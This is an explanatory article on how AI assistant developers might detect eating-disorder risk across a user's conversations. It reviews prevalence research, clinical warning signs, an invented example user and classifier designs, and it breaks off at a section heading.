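# Detecting eating-disorder risk across conversations with AI assistants

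## Eating disorders, ordinary dieting and what an AI assistant can see

An eating disorder is a diagnosable illness that disturbs how a person eats and, in most cases, how they see their weight or shape. The best-known forms are anorexia nervosa, bulimia nervosa and binge-eating disorder. People with these illnesses ask AI assistants, the chat programs that run on large language models, about meals, calories, exercise and body measurements. The far more numerous people who just want to lose some weight ask about the same things, often in the same words.

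People might ask an AI assistant for a week's meal plan with the calories counted for very different reasons. An office worker might want one after overeating in December, and a rower might need one because she races in a weight class. Someone recovering from an eating disorder might want to make sure of eating enough, while someone with anorexia might want to eat less than the day before. A plan that suits the rower could worsen the illness of the person with anorexia, but refusing the office worker would be over-refusal, which means declining a request that was appropriate to answer. An assistant that treated every question about calories as a symptom would often make this mistake. A single message rarely shows who is asking, but a series of messages, in one conversation or over several, may give more evidence.

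### The illnesses

In *Eating disorders*, a chapter of England's official mental-health survey for 2023/4, Ridout, Young and colleagues define the disorders in line with the two main diagnostic manuals. A person with anorexia nervosa has a significantly low body weight, an intense fear of gaining weight and a disturbed perception of their own body. The World Health Organization's manual, the ICD-11, also accepts clinically significant weight loss in place of a low weight. A person with bulimia nervosa binges repeatedly, tries to compensate after each binge by purging, fasting or exercising excessively, and bases their self-regard too heavily on weight and shape. A person with binge-eating disorder eats unusually large amounts with a sense of having lost control and is markedly distressed by it, but does not try to compensate afterwards. The manuals also have a residual category, "other specified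 feeding or eating disorder", for illness that causes real impairment or distress without meeting the full criteria for any named condition.

The wider term "disordered eating" covers harmful eating or weight-control behaviour that may not meet the criteria for a diagnosis. Faria, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *The global prevalence of eating disorders in children and young people*, cite an estimate that 22.4% of children and young people worldwide have disordered eating. They treat it as a possible sign of vulnerability to an eating disorder and warn against reading the estimate as a measure of how many people need specialist care.

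Estimates of how common eating disorders are depend heavily on how researchers look for them. In the English survey, clinically trained interviewers assessed adults who had screened positive on a short questionnaire. From these interviews, Ridout and colleagues estimated that 1.3% of adults, or about 600,000 people, had an eating disorder in the past year. The estimate is based on only 26 cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 2.2%. The true figure is probably higher, because the interviewers found another 13 people with an eating disorder who had screened negative, and the study protocol excluded them from the count. Between 2% and 5% of people have an eating disorder at some point in their lives, according to *Eating Disorders* (2025), a review in the medical journal *JAMA*. Binge-eating disorder is the most common of the three main forms. *The Nutrient–Skin Connection*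 cites a 2019 systematic review that found lifetime rates among women of 2.8% for binge-eating disorder, 1.9% for bulimia and 1.4% for anorexia. The corresponding rates among men were 1.0%, 0.6% and 0.2%.

Estimates for young people vary much more. Faria and colleagues pooled nine studies of people aged up to 24 and estimated that 5.23% had an eating disorder at any one time, with a confidence interval from 0.41% to 10.05%. Single studies ranged from 0.25% to 22.2%, and the choice of diagnostic interview statistically accounted for most of the variation. Estimates differ widely even within England, where a 2023 survey of young people found 12.5% for ages 17 to 19, while the adult survey, with fieldwork from about the same time, found 2.5% for ages 16 to 24. In the pooled studies, the prevalence of anorexia was 0.54%, compared with 1.11% for bulimia and 4.88% for the residual category. (Each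 figure comes from a different set of studies, so they do not sum to the overall 5.23%.) A detector built around the textbook picture of anorexia would therefore be designed for a minority of the people who are ill.

Eating disorders often begin while people are still minors. The meta-analysis *Age at onset of mental disorders worldwide* puts the peak age of onset at 15.5 years and the median at 18. About 48% of cases begin by 18 and 82% by 25.

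Eating disorders can also be fatal. *All-cause and cause-specific mortality risk in individuals with eating disorders* (2026) combined 83 studies and found that people with an eating disorder died at 4.92 times the rate of the general population. The ratio was 5.52 for anorexia, but the difference was not statistically significant for binge-eating disorder. The *JAMA* review gives 5.1 deaths per 1,000 person-years for anorexia, or about five deaths a year among a thousand patients. In *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Mortality in Patients With Anorexia Nervosa*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2025) attribute 21% of deaths among people with anorexia to suicide and 19% to heart problems.

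Most of the research behind such ratios comes from specialist clinics, which see the sickest patients. Lai and colleagues found a pooled ratio for anorexia of 2.60 in the four studies that drew on whole populations and 6.11 in the clinic studies, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Ratios from English general-practice records are also lower than those from clinics. *Mortality and hospital admissions in people with eating disorders* reports a death rate 2.15 times the comparison group's for any eating disorder and 3.49 times for anorexia, with no evidence of an increase for bulimia. The users of a general-purpose assistant probably resemble general-practice patients more than hospital inpatients, so the lower ratios may be the better guide to them, though even a doubled or tripled death rate is serious in people this young.

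Sex is a poor basis for ruling out an eating disorder. Ridout and colleagues found eating disorders in 1.9% of women and 0.5% of men, with overlapping uncertainty intervals, and they note that clinicians and researchers have long overlooked men, whose symptoms may differ from women's. In the general-practice records, the relative rise in mortality was larger for men than for women, though Lai and colleagues found the two sexes about equal for anorexia.

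### How many people are trying to lose weight

Feng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal trends in obesity prevalence, weight loss attempts, and weight loss*, analysed a national health survey and found that 47.9% of American adults in 2021–2023 had tried to lose weight during the previous year, slightly down from 51.0% in 2017–2020. Many had a medical reason to lose weight. About 40% of adults were obese, and people with high blood pressure or prediabetes were more likely than others to have tried.

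The figures for teenagers are close to those for adults. In *Trends in Obesity, Overweight, and Attempted Weight Loss*, Yang, Krill and colleagues (2026) report that 44.5% of American high school students (55.1% of girls and 34.8% of boys) said in a 2023 federal school survey that they were trying to lose weight. *Trends in Weight Loss Attempts and Strategies Among US Adolescents* reports a higher share, 65.7% in 2021–2023, among older teenagers with overweight or obesity.

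Far more people try to lose weight than have an eating disorder. If the English rate of 1.3% held in the United States, about 37 adults would have tried to lose weight for every adult with an eating disorder, though the survey's margin of error allows anything from 22 to 60. The estimate is lower for young people. Dividing the high school figure by the 5.23% from Faria and colleagues gives between eight and nine, but their interval is so wide that the true ratio could be four or a hundred. These comparisons are rough because they mix countries and age bands. The groups also overlap, since a student with anorexia would presumably answer yes when a survey asks whether she is trying to lose weight. Yang and colleagues point out that the survey doesn't show whether the students were eating sensibly or harming themselves. A large group of people with disordered eating falls between healthy dieters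 and patients.

### Body mass index

Body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A person who weighs 70 kg and is 1.75 m tall has a BMI of 22.9. The English survey's categories for adults are underweight (below 18.5), healthy (18.5 to 25), overweight (25 to 30) and obese (30 or more). These cut-offs do not apply to adolescents, whose BMI has to be compared with growth charts for their age and sex.

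BMI alone is a poor test of who is at risk, even though an assistant can calculate it instantly, because serious illness occurs at every weight. None of the 26 people with an eating disorder in the English survey was underweight. Ridout and colleagues caution that this may partly reflect who agreed to take part and who was willing to give a weight, but other evidence is consistent with it. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists in the Context of Eating Disorders* cites a figure of less than 6% of eating-disorder patients being medically underweight. People with bulimia usually stay in or near the normal weight range and can still develop serious medical complications. Someone who has lost a great deal of weight quickly may also still have a healthy-looking BMI, since a single reading doesn't show how their weight has changed. BMI doesn't account for muscle either, so the rower may be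 classed as overweight.

A very low BMI is a reason for concern, even though a normal one is no reassurance. *All-cause and cause-specific mortality risk in individuals with eating disorders* found higher mortality at lower BMI. Lai and colleagues saw the same pattern in anorexia, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

An assistant also has to rely on the height and weight the user types, because it doesn't measure either. Even in an ordinary health survey, Feng and colleagues found that BMI calculated from self-reports was 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than BMI calculated from measurements, because people overstated their height and understated their weight. Someone with an eating disorder may have stronger reasons to misreport, in either direction.

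### What reaches the assistant

When a user sends a message, the software passes it to the language model along with the earlier turns of the same conversation. A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply, and a conversation is one continuous thread of turns. In a very long conversation, the software may drop the oldest turns or replace them with a summary. A new conversation starts blank unless the product has cross-conversation memory, which is information the assistant keeps from one conversation and uses in a later one. This memory might be a few stored notes ("vegetarian, training for a half-marathon") or a search through old conversations. Some products also use age prediction, which estimates from behaviour or account data whether the user is under 18.

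Suppose a user asks for her BMI on Monday. On Thursday, in a new thread, she asks for a meal plan, and ten days later, in a third thread, she asks why she feels cold and dizzy so often. Without memory, the model receives each question separately, and none is remarkable on its own. If the system has memory, whether the model can connect the questions depends on what the system stored. Notes designed to capture preferences may include the meal plan and leave out the dizziness.

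A clinician has far more information than an AI assistant. The physical effects listed in the *JAMA* review include a slow heartbeat, abnormal blood salts and loss of bone density, and finding them takes an examination, a blood test or a scan. In the English survey, interviewers judged whether each symptom was present rather than simply recording the answers. In several of the studies that Faria and colleagues reviewed, researchers questioned a parent as well as the child. An assistant has only the user's words and any pictures or files the user attaches, and in the early stages of an illness those words may leave out what matters most. Faria and colleagues note that young people may conceal their difficulties, some from shame and some because the symptoms are ego-syntonic, which means that the person experiences them as fitting their own values and identity and so does not see a problem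 to report. However, an assistant can receive a question at the moment it occurs to someone, even at night, and a clinic mostly can't.

Software can respond to signs of an eating disorder in a conversation in two ways. In the first, the language model adjusts its reply. Its training and the developer's instructions can make it more likely to leave out calorie counts or ask how the person is doing. The adjustment leaves no separate record, and the same words may produce a careful reply one time and an ordinary meal plan the next.

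The alternative is a risk classifier, a model that reads text and outputs a score or label for suspected risk. The developer chooses a threshold, and a score above it triggers a fixed step, such as showing a helpline or sending the conversation to a human reviewer. Unlike an assistant, a classifier cannot ask the user a question. But a developer can count its mistakes on thousands of conversations that people have already labelled. The developer can also have it read several threads together, whereas the assistant handles them only one at a time.

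### Counting a test's mistakes

Medicine has standard terms for measuring those mistakes, and they apply to classifiers as well as questionnaires. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition that a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, and it falls as the condition becomes rarer among the people tested, even if the test stays the same.

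In the English survey, 187 of the people who screened positive on the questionnaire went on to the clinical examination, and 26 of them had an eating disorder. That is a positive predictive value of about 14%, before weighting for dropout. Ridout and colleagues say they cannot calculate the questionnaire's sensitivity or specificity. To do that, they would have needed to examine a fair sample of the people who screened negative, but they examined only those picked for possible autism or psychosis. Similarly, a developer who reviews only the conversations a classifier flags can estimate its positive predictive value but not how many cases it missed.

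## What clinicians look for and which signs appear only over time

Someone has to decide which conversations show risk before anyone can count a classifier's mistakes. This takes clinical knowledge that most software developers lack. Winecoff and Klyman (2025) tried to gather that knowledge for *From Symptoms to Systems* by asking 15 eating-disorder specialists which exchanges with AI systems worried them.

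### Interviews with 15 specialists

Ten of the 15 specialists were psychologists or academic researchers. The others were a psychiatrist, a dietitian, an educator and activist, and two people who had analysed online communities for a research company. Winecoff and Klyman first recruited people they knew, who then suggested others. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Some specialists had helped build digital treatments. Others knew little about AI, so the interviewers explained the technology to them or talked about social media instead. Winecoff sorted the transcripts into themes in two rounds, discussing them with Klyman in between. The pair then sent the specialists a draft to correct.

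The study grew out of a mismatch between AI safety checks, which mostly look for answers that openly promote disordered eating or self-harm, and the approach of clinicians, who pay more attention to small influences that add up. An early benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, excluded dieting advice and negative body image from its eating-disorder category, although both are well-documented risk factors.

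The resulting taxonomy has seven categories, each describing something an AI system might do. The broadest is generalised advice on diet and health, such as meal plans, calorie estimates and healthy BMI ranges. Most users want such advice, but it may not suit someone with an eating disorder. Brittany Matheson of Stanford gave the example of a doughnut, which may be a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but the healthiest one for someone with anorexia. A person with anorexia may also turn general guidance into rigid rules.

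Two categories of help are more plainly harmful: encouraging disordered behaviours, such as purging or extreme restriction, and helping users hide symptoms from family or carers. Another category is creating "thinspiration", the term in online eating-disorder communities for pictures and text that glorify thinness. Many readers could dismiss the narrow ideal in magazines as irrelevant to them, but an image generator can give the idealised body the user's own height, hair colour and ethnicity.

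The remaining categories are harder to see in a single answer. An assistant can reinforce negative self-beliefs by agreeing with users' self-criticism or by ranking them against other people. It can promote excessive focus on the body, even through a relaxation exercise that directs attention to the stomach or thighs. It can also perpetuate narrow views of who has eating disorders. The activist Sharon Maxwell said that recommending weight loss on the assumption that only thin people are ill lets someone like her go undiagnosed for 19 years.

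Clinicians use tone, personal history and body language to judge whether a question about food is innocent. Savannah Erwin, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, gave the example of a patient who asks why she needs so many calories. A clinician would ask about her uncertainty over feeding herself rather than argue about the number, but an AI system tends just to answer the question. The specialists disagreed about whether weight-loss advice ever does more good than harm.

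Winecoff and Klyman accept that earlier messages may sometimes help a system distinguish routine questions from dangerous ones. A user's questions can drift from nutrition towards disordered eating within one session or over several. Negative self-beliefs are especially hard to catch because each exchange may look harmless while the effect builds over many turns. Small differences in wording also matter. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) reports that the clinicians consulted want an assistant to distinguish a user who stays at home out of sadness from one who stays at home as punishment for eating.

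One of the specialists, Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, had seen software miss such a cue. An early version of a chatbot she worked on asked users to name something they appreciated about themselves and praised whatever they wrote. Clinicians who read the exchanges found that some users had named signs of their own thinness, and the team changed the design.

Winecoff and Klyman interviewed no one specifically as a patient or carer, partly because they feared that discussing triggering exchanges could harm people who had been ill. They therefore can't say how such exchanges unfold in daily life, or how the risks differ between anorexia and binge-eating disorder. They also didn't test AI systems systematically, so their taxonomy lists what could go wrong but not how often it does. Recruiting through personal networks may also have favoured specialists with similar views.

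The taxonomy is also hard to use for detection because it classifies the assistant's answers, while a detector has to work from the user's messages. Some categories are easy to apply to users, since a user who gets help with concealment has usually asked for it. But an assistant's narrow view of who gets ill reveals almost nothing about the user.

The boundaries between the categories are also unclear to people who apply them. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) turned the seven categories into a rubric for scoring assistants' answers, and a rater with clinical expertise independently scored answers to 30 questions. Agreement between the rater's scores and the study's own was only 0.54 for narrow views and 0.62 for concealment, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

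### Denial and concealment

A clinician can ask about symptoms directly, but patients often hide them. *Denying and Concealing Eating Disorders* (Eating Disorders Review, 2008) describes a survey of 401 people by Walter Vandereycken and Ina Van Humbeeck of the Catholic University of Leuven, conducted through the websites of two patient organisations in Belgium and the Netherlands. Respondents were 25 on average. The researchers classed them as former patients, though more than half were still receiving follow-up treatment.

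Between 57% and 73% of respondents, depending on the behaviour, described their concealment as a deliberate strategy. Yet more than half also said that at the start they had not realised their behaviour was abnormal. A person can hide something from her parents to stop them interfering without thinking of it as an illness. Vandereycken and Van Humbeeck argue that clinicians should often read "denying" as "not admitting". Health warnings had little or no effect on 80% of respondents, who ignored them, played them down or assumed that the harm would happen to someone else. The survey relied on memory and on people who had joined or visited a patient organisation, so it leaves out anyone who never came to see themselves as ill.

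People also conceal disordered eating for reasons other than shame and ego-syntonic symptoms. *Examining the Factor Structure and Subgroup Invariance*, a 2026 paper on a scale that measures such denial, reports that some people get a feeling of achievement or control from the behaviour and fear that someone will intervene. Most want to avoid stigma. *Perceived clinician stigma and its impact on eating disorder treatment experiences* cites a British survey of 101 women, recruited through a parenting website, in which 70% had not disclosed their symptoms because of shame or fear of judgement.

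Concealment affects questionnaires as well as conversations. Vandereycken (2006), in *Dealing with Denial in Anorexia Nervosa*, reports that 13 of 40 patients entering hospital with anorexia scored below the cut-off on a standard questionnaire. In *Now you see it, Now you don't*, a quarter of adolescents with a diagnosed eating disorder rated themselves below the clinical cut-off. In *Denial and minimization in adolescents with anorexia nervosa*, 15 of 86 patients denied restricting food and 21 minimised it. Their BMI did not differ significantly from that of the 50 who admitted it, so the deniers were not simply the milder cases. Denial may well be more common among people whose illness nobody has noticed, since someone had already noticed it in all these patients.

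People may tell an AI assistant things they do not tell a clinician. Winecoff and Klyman suggest that a chatbot feels private, which could remove some of the shame that stops people from asking for help hiding an eating disorder. Many of the former patients in the Leuven survey had looked for information on how to hide their illness better. A teenager who would never tell a doctor that she wants to deceive her parents may ask an assistant for help deceiving them, and that request is evidence of the illness.

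### The questions in the SCOFF

The SCOFF is a five-question screening test for eating disorders. Morgan, Reid and Lacey (1999), in *The SCOFF questionnaire*, wanted something that doctors without specialist training could remember, because patients often come to them with a physical complaint and do not mention eating. The name comes from a key word in each question: Sick, Control, One, Fat and Food. In the version printed in AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*, a digest for American family doctors, the test asks whether people

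- make themselves sick because they feel uncomfortably full;
- worry that they have lost control over how much they eat;
- have recently lost more than one stone (14 pounds) within three months;
- think they are fat when others say they are too thin;
- would say that food dominates their life.

Two or more "yes" answers count as a positive result. The test misses some cases and flags some healthy people, and even a correct positive result is only a reason to do a proper assessment.

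*The use and misuse of the SCOFF screening measure over two decades* (Coop, Clark and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons for caution about having software look for the same five things in a user's messages. Three of the review's five authors created the test. Of the 180 articles they examined, 117 had used it inappropriately, often by treating a positive result almost as a diagnosis. They insist that the five questions work only as a whole, so a "yes" to one of them should not count as a measured symptom. The original validation covered anorexia and bulimia. Nobody has robustly validated the test for disordered eating short of a diagnosis or for predicting who will become ill later, two things an assistant's developer would want to know about.

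The SCOFF also depends on someone asking the questions and the respondent answering honestly. A user who wants lunch ideas has no reason to mention whether food dominates her life. *Prevalence and correlates of disordered eating at a large state university* quotes another short test, which includes a direct question about whether the person ever eats in secret. Software that only reads conversations has to infer such things from users' requests, and four signs are more useful for that than any single answer.

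### Targets that keep moving down

Winecoff and Klyman report that patients with eating disorders often lower their goal weight as they lose weight. Research on perfectionism offers an explanation. Riley, Lee and colleagues (2007), in *A randomised controlled trial of cognitive-behaviour therapy for clinical perfectionism*, describe people whose self-worth depends largely on meeting demanding standards they set themselves, and who pursue those standards despite the harm. *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Eating Disorders* explains that when such people also have an eating disorder, they apply these standards to food and weight, which intensifies their dieting, exercise and checking. *'Terminal anorexia'*, written from lived experience, adds that young people unsure of their identity may come to define achievement by what they eat and weigh. Reaching the target weight then brings little relief.

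Patients describe something similar, though it does not always centre on weight. Petersson, Johnsson and Perseius (2017), in *A Sisyphean task*, interviewed 15 women in treatment, all of whom knew that perfection was out of reach. One had planned to relax her standards when she left her old school, but resumed the effort as soon as her new classmates thought she was clever. Only eight of the women talked about a perfect body as an aim. The target can also be an amount of food. Eikey (2021), in *Effects of diet and fitness apps on eating disorder behaviours*, interviewed 24 university women with self-reported or diagnosed eating disorders, and many said they competed with themselves and the app to eat less each day.

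*Desire to Be Underweight* (Eikey, Reddy and colleagues, 2017) studied the 2012 profiles of 18,601 adults on a popular weight-loss app and found that 6.78% had set a goal weight below the healthy range. Just over half of those users had started at a healthy weight, and about a third were already underweight. Every user who started underweight set an underweight goal. The researchers treated these goals as a marker of possible disordered eating but did not examine any of the users. Each profile held only one goal, so the data can't show how many people had lowered theirs.

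A goal weight in the healthy range does not rule out an eating disorder. Of the 19 women in Eikey's study who reported an ideal weight, 17 named one in that range, but most of the 19 showed symptoms on at least one questionnaire.

People can have ordinary reasons for lowering a target weight. Someone with obesity may divide a long weight loss into stages and set a new goal after finishing each one. An athlete may move to a lighter class, and anyone can mistype a number and correct it. A single message can reveal a very low goal, which is itself a reason for concern, but it usually can't show that a goal has changed. To detect a change, software needs the old goal, some indication that the user reached it, and the new one. It also needs the user's height and weight to distinguish someone with obesity who has reached a milestone from someone whose goals are falling below the healthy range.

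### Repeated BMI and weight checks

Clinicians use the term "body checking" for repeated attempts to assess one's size, shape or weight. *Revisiting the Postulates of Etiological Models of Eating Disorders* lists frequent weighing, looking in the mirror and asking others for reassurance about one's appearance as examples. Asking an assistant to calculate one's BMI or to say whether the result is all right could serve the same purpose.

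Body checking is also common in healthy people. *An experimental analysis of body checking* calls it normal among young women, but notes that most patients do it, and more often. Healthy people may also check for different reasons than patients do, according to *Longer-term consequences of increased body checking in women at risk*. Bodybuilders weigh themselves and track their food as part of their sport. Studies have linked these habits to eating-disorder symptoms, but *Towards a Sustainable Nutrition Paradigm in Physique Sport* describes the research on their role as mixed.

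The usual theory is that body checking keeps an eating disorder going, but *Revisiting the Postulates* questions whether that holds in the longer term. *Temporal Associations Between Body Checking and Eating Pathology in Adolescent Girls*, the protocol for a 2026 study, describes a plan to track checking and symptoms through repeated short surveys in daily life. It mentions two earlier studies of this type in which students checked their bodies slightly less as the research went on, perhaps because reporting each check made them more aware of the habit. For detection, the difference in frequency matters more than the dispute over cause, since frequent checking can be a sign of an illness without making it worse.

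Repeated requests to calculate BMI are informative because an adult's height hardly changes, so the result changes only if weight does. For someone 1.75 m tall, gaining or losing a kilogram changes BMI by only about 0.3. A user who asks every day learns almost nothing from the number, which suggests that he or she may be looking for reassurance.

Repeated requests for calculations based on body weight aren't always a sign of an eating disorder. The user might be calculating figures for a whole family, testing a spreadsheet, doing homework or preparing for a doctor's appointment. A single request can't show how often someone asks, and a count of requests can mislead unless the software also records when each one came and whose measurements it used. Three calculations in a week, each for a slightly lower weight, are more worrying than three in five minutes, which may be one person correcting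 a typing error.

### Requests to hide eating or weight loss

Hiding symptoms can delay treatment, because relatives' concern is often the first step towards getting help. If an assistant makes the concealment more convincing, the person most likely to notice the symptoms may miss them. Winecoff and Klyman warn that some requests hide their purpose. Erwin imagined a teenager asking which behaviours a parent should look out for, in the same words a worried parent would use, and then avoiding those behaviours.

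Wanting privacy is normal. *Psychometric Properties of the Self-Concealment Scale in Spanish Adolescents* notes that most people have some secret they try to hide. An adult may not want colleagues to know about a weight-loss drug. A teenager may want to avoid a relative's remarks about her body. Some former patients in the Leuven survey said such remarks had kept them from getting help.

Of the four signs, concealment is the one a single message can come closest to showing, because some users say openly what they want to hide and from whom. More often the request is vague. Someone who wants an excuse to leave a family meal early may be avoiding food, an argument or a relative. Earlier messages about weight goals make it more likely that the user is avoiding food, while an earlier complaint about the relative makes it less likely.

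### Hints of age

A person's youth changes what the other signs mean. Eating disorders often begin in the teens, and anorexia rarely starts before puberty or after 40, according to the MSD Manuals. Nandini Datta, a Stanford clinician interviewed by Winecoff and Klyman, said that casual dieting by children and adolescents can quickly turn into extreme restriction. Other specialists thought young people were less able to question confident advice. Minors also usually have a parent or carer who could step in, so hiding the signs at home is more serious.

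An assistant that doesn't know a user's age may apply the adult BMI categories to a teenager and mistake a healthy weight goal for an unhealthy one, or the reverse.

Users rarely state their age when asking about food, so it has to be inferred from mentions of homework, a school sport or permission from a parent. Adults may mention these things too, since some teach, some have children in school, and many live with their parents. Several hints that agree are stronger evidence than any one of them, but even a confident age estimate, whether from a person or an age-prediction system, doesn't show whether the user is ill, and adults can also be at risk.

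### An invented example

Suppose a user called Robin sends five requests over three weeks, each in a new conversation. The third column of the table shows what someone reading all the requests up to that day could reasonably conclude.

| Day | Robin's request | What the requests so far show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ideas for balanced lunches | An interest in food | Almost everything about Robin |
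| 6 | A BMI calculation, with a result inside the adult healthy range | Robin's stated height and weight | Robin's age, the reason for asking, and whether the figures are true |
| 12 | Help with a new weight goal below the healthy range, after reaching one inside it | The target moved down after Robin reached it | Whether Robin mistyped, competes in a sport or is under medical care |
| 16 | A homework plan that fits around a school timetable | Robin may be a minor | Whether Robin is a pupil, a teacher or a parent |
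| 20 | A way to explain missed dinners to a parent | Robin is missing meals and may want to hide the reason | Why Robin misses dinner, and what the parent already knows |

The first two requests are ordinary. A single BMI calculation isn't repeated checking, so the example never shows that sign. Concern begins on day 12 because, if Robin is an adult, the weight Robin has reached is healthy and the new goal has no obvious health benefit. The same sequence would have meant much less if the first goal had been a milestone for someone with obesity and the second had still been in the healthy range.

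The timetable on day 16 has nothing to do with food, so a filter that looked only for words about eating would discard it. But it suggests Robin may be a pupil, in which case the adult ranges used on days 6 and 12 may be wrong. A BMI below the adult range can be normal for a young teenager, so the new goal might be less extreme than it looked, or the starting weight might already have been too low. Software would need Robin's age and sex to tell. Even without them, a possible minor who keeps trying to lose weight is a concern.

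On its own, the request on day 20 could come from any teenager who stayed late at football practice. After the other four, it suggests that a young person who has already lost weight is missing meals and may want to keep a parent from finding out why. That justifies concern, but it is not a diagnosis. A school wrestler who trains at dinner time and is trying to reach a lighter weight class could send the same five requests, though that goal would deserve attention too. None of the five requests clearly answers any of the SCOFF's questions. Robin has lost some weight, for instance, but never says how much or how quickly.

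The requests also differ greatly in how much they contribute to the conclusion. Without the lunches on day 1, it would hardly change. Without the new goal on day 12, we would know only that the user may be a pupil, likes balanced lunches, once asked for a BMI and has missed some dinners. A program that only counted messages about food would give the lunches and the new goal equal weight.

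## How classifiers read a sequence of messages

To weigh Robin's requests instead of counting them, a developer has to decide how much text a risk classifier reads at once and what it keeps between messages. The developer can score each message alone, score a window of recent turns, add up evidence over time, or have a language model judge the whole transcript or a running summary. Most of the experiments on eating disorders come from competitions where research teams tried to identify people with anorexia from their social-media posts. The results are informative about the designs, but much less so about how well any of them would work on requests to an AI assistant.

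### Scoring each message alone

The simplest classifier converts a single message into numbers, such as word counts or an embedding, and computes a score from them. An embedding is a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The classifier processes each message once and stores nothing, so it takes little compute and adds little privacy risk.

This works for a user who says outright that she wants to hide her weight loss from her mother. It would probably miss Robin. On day 12 the classifier would see a new goal weight but not Robin's height, which was in the BMI request six days earlier, so it couldn't tell that the goal was below the healthy range. On day 20 it would see the missed dinners but not the goal weight.

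The developer could lower the threshold, but false alarms build up when a system checks every message. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent. A healthy user who sends 500 messages then has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm.

Training such a classifier is also difficult because researchers usually know which people are ill but not which of their messages show it. If every message from someone with anorexia counts as a positive example, the classifier also learns from unrelated messages, such as remarks about films. *Text Classification For Early Detection of Eating Disorders and Depression in Spanish* describes a system from a team at the research centre Vicomtech that first labelled each message, since some messages represent their author's condition better than others.

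### Scoring a window of recent turns

A window classifier reads the last few turns together and drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives. It can therefore learn combinations of turns, such as a user setting a new goal soon after reaching the old one.

On day 20, a window of three messages would contain Robin's new goal, the school timetable and the missed dinners, but not the earlier BMI request with Robin's height. A window of five would contain everything, but only because Robin asked about nothing else. Thirty questions about chemistry homework would have pushed out all the earlier signs. Robin also started a new conversation each time, so a window limited to one conversation would never contain more than one request.

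A longer window catches slower changes but takes more computation, since a classifier with a ten-message window reads most messages ten times. One sentence about a missed meal also makes up a smaller share of a longer text, so it may have less effect on the score.

### Adding up evidence

An additive classifier keeps a running total instead of the messages. The textbook version starts from the probability that any given user has an eating disorder and adjusts it for each sign using a likelihood ratio, which is the share of people with an eating disorder who show the sign divided by the share of people without one who do. A ratio of 3 means the sign is three times as common among people with the disorder as among people without it. A ratio of 1 means it is equally common in both groups, so it doesn't change the probability.

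The calculation uses odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability. Each sign multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio (LR). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after n signs = log(p / (1 − p)) + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + … + log LRₙ

Here p is the starting probability. The table applies the rule to Robin, with p = 2% and likelihood ratios of 1.5, 3 and 6. These figures are made up for illustration.

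| Day | Robin's request | Made-up likelihood ratio | Log-odds so far | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None yet | – | −3.89 | 2% |
| 1 | Balanced lunches | 1 | −3.89 | 2% |
| 6 | BMI calculation | 1.5 | −3.49 | 3% |
| 12 | New goal below the healthy range | 6 | −1.69 | 16% |
| 16 | Homework timetable | 1 | −1.69 | 16% |
| 20 | Explaining missed dinners | 3 | −0.60 | 36% |

No single request gets Robin anywhere near 36%. Even the new goal would raise the starting 2% only to 11% by itself.

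The result is too high because the rule assumes that the signs are independent within each group, meaning that showing one sign does not make another more likely among people with an eating disorder or among people without one. Robin's signs are not independent. A healthy school wrestler who is cutting weight may set a low goal, calculate his BMI and miss dinner, all for the same reason. Once the classifier has counted the goal, the missed dinners add less than they would alone, so their ratio might be 1.5 instead of 3. If nearly everyone who sets a new goal checks their BMI first, the BMI request adds nothing, and its ratio falls to 1. With these corrections, which are also made up, the probability is about 16%, less than half the original answer.

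Repeated requests can cause the same error. If the classifier multiplied the odds of risk by 1.5 for each BMI calculation, a user who calculated ten BMIs for a family spreadsheet would reach an estimated probability of 54%. A developer can count repeated requests only once, give older evidence less weight, or fit all the weights together on labelled data so that overlapping signs aren't each counted in full. The last option requires many labelled histories.

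The additive rule can also miss evidence. Robin's timetable has a ratio of about 1 by itself and matters only because it changes how to interpret the other requests. A plain sum does not account for this effect unless the developer adds a separate term for the combination.

*UNSL at eRisk 2019* (Burdisso, Errecalde and Montes-y-Gómez, 2019) describes a working additive classifier called SS3. During training, it learns a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly each word belongs to a category. In the paper's example, "sushi" scores 0.85 for food and 0.02 for sports, while "the" scores 0 for both. To detect anorexia, SS3 adds up the anorexia and control values of all the words in a person's posts and raises an alarm when the anorexia total exceeds the control total. It flagged one user after the 42nd post. The totals are not true log-odds, but correlated signs cause the same problem for them,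 because related words tend to appear together and each adds to the total.

SS3's main advantage is that it needs little computation. It processes each new post once, so a history of n posts takes n steps. A classifier that re-reads the entire history after every post takes n(n + 1)/2 steps, as Burdisso and colleagues point out. For 500 posts, that is 125,250 steps, compared with 500 for SS3. SS3 can also highlight the words that triggered an alarm, which helps a human reviewer check it.

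### Having a language model judge the transcript

A large language model can follow written instructions to check a whole transcript for signs such as falling goal weights and attempts at concealment, then return a score with its reasons. It could link the height on day 6 to the goal on day 12, and take the timetable into account without anyone having specified how much timetables should count. It might also recognise the wrestler if he had mentioned his sport.

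This design requires the most computation. If the model re-reads everything after each message, the computation grows as Burdisso and colleagues describe, and each reading takes far more computation than adding up word values. A developer can run the check less often, perhaps once a day, but then an alarm may come a day late. The system must also keep the full text, including the parts unrelated to food.

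Keeping a running summary takes less compute than rereading the whole transcript. After each turn, the model updates a short note and assesses that note instead of the transcript. However, it has to select what to keep before later messages show which details matter. A summary written on day 6 might record that Robin asked for a BMI and got a healthy result, but omit the height needed on day 12. A mistake in the note can also persist, because the model no longer has the original message to check against.

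If the model answers "70%", the actual share of such users who are ill may be higher or lower. To find that share, a developer has to compare many of the model's answers with whether the users were ill. The developer also has to check the model's reasons, which can sound convincing even when its judgement is wrong.

### The eRisk anorexia tasks

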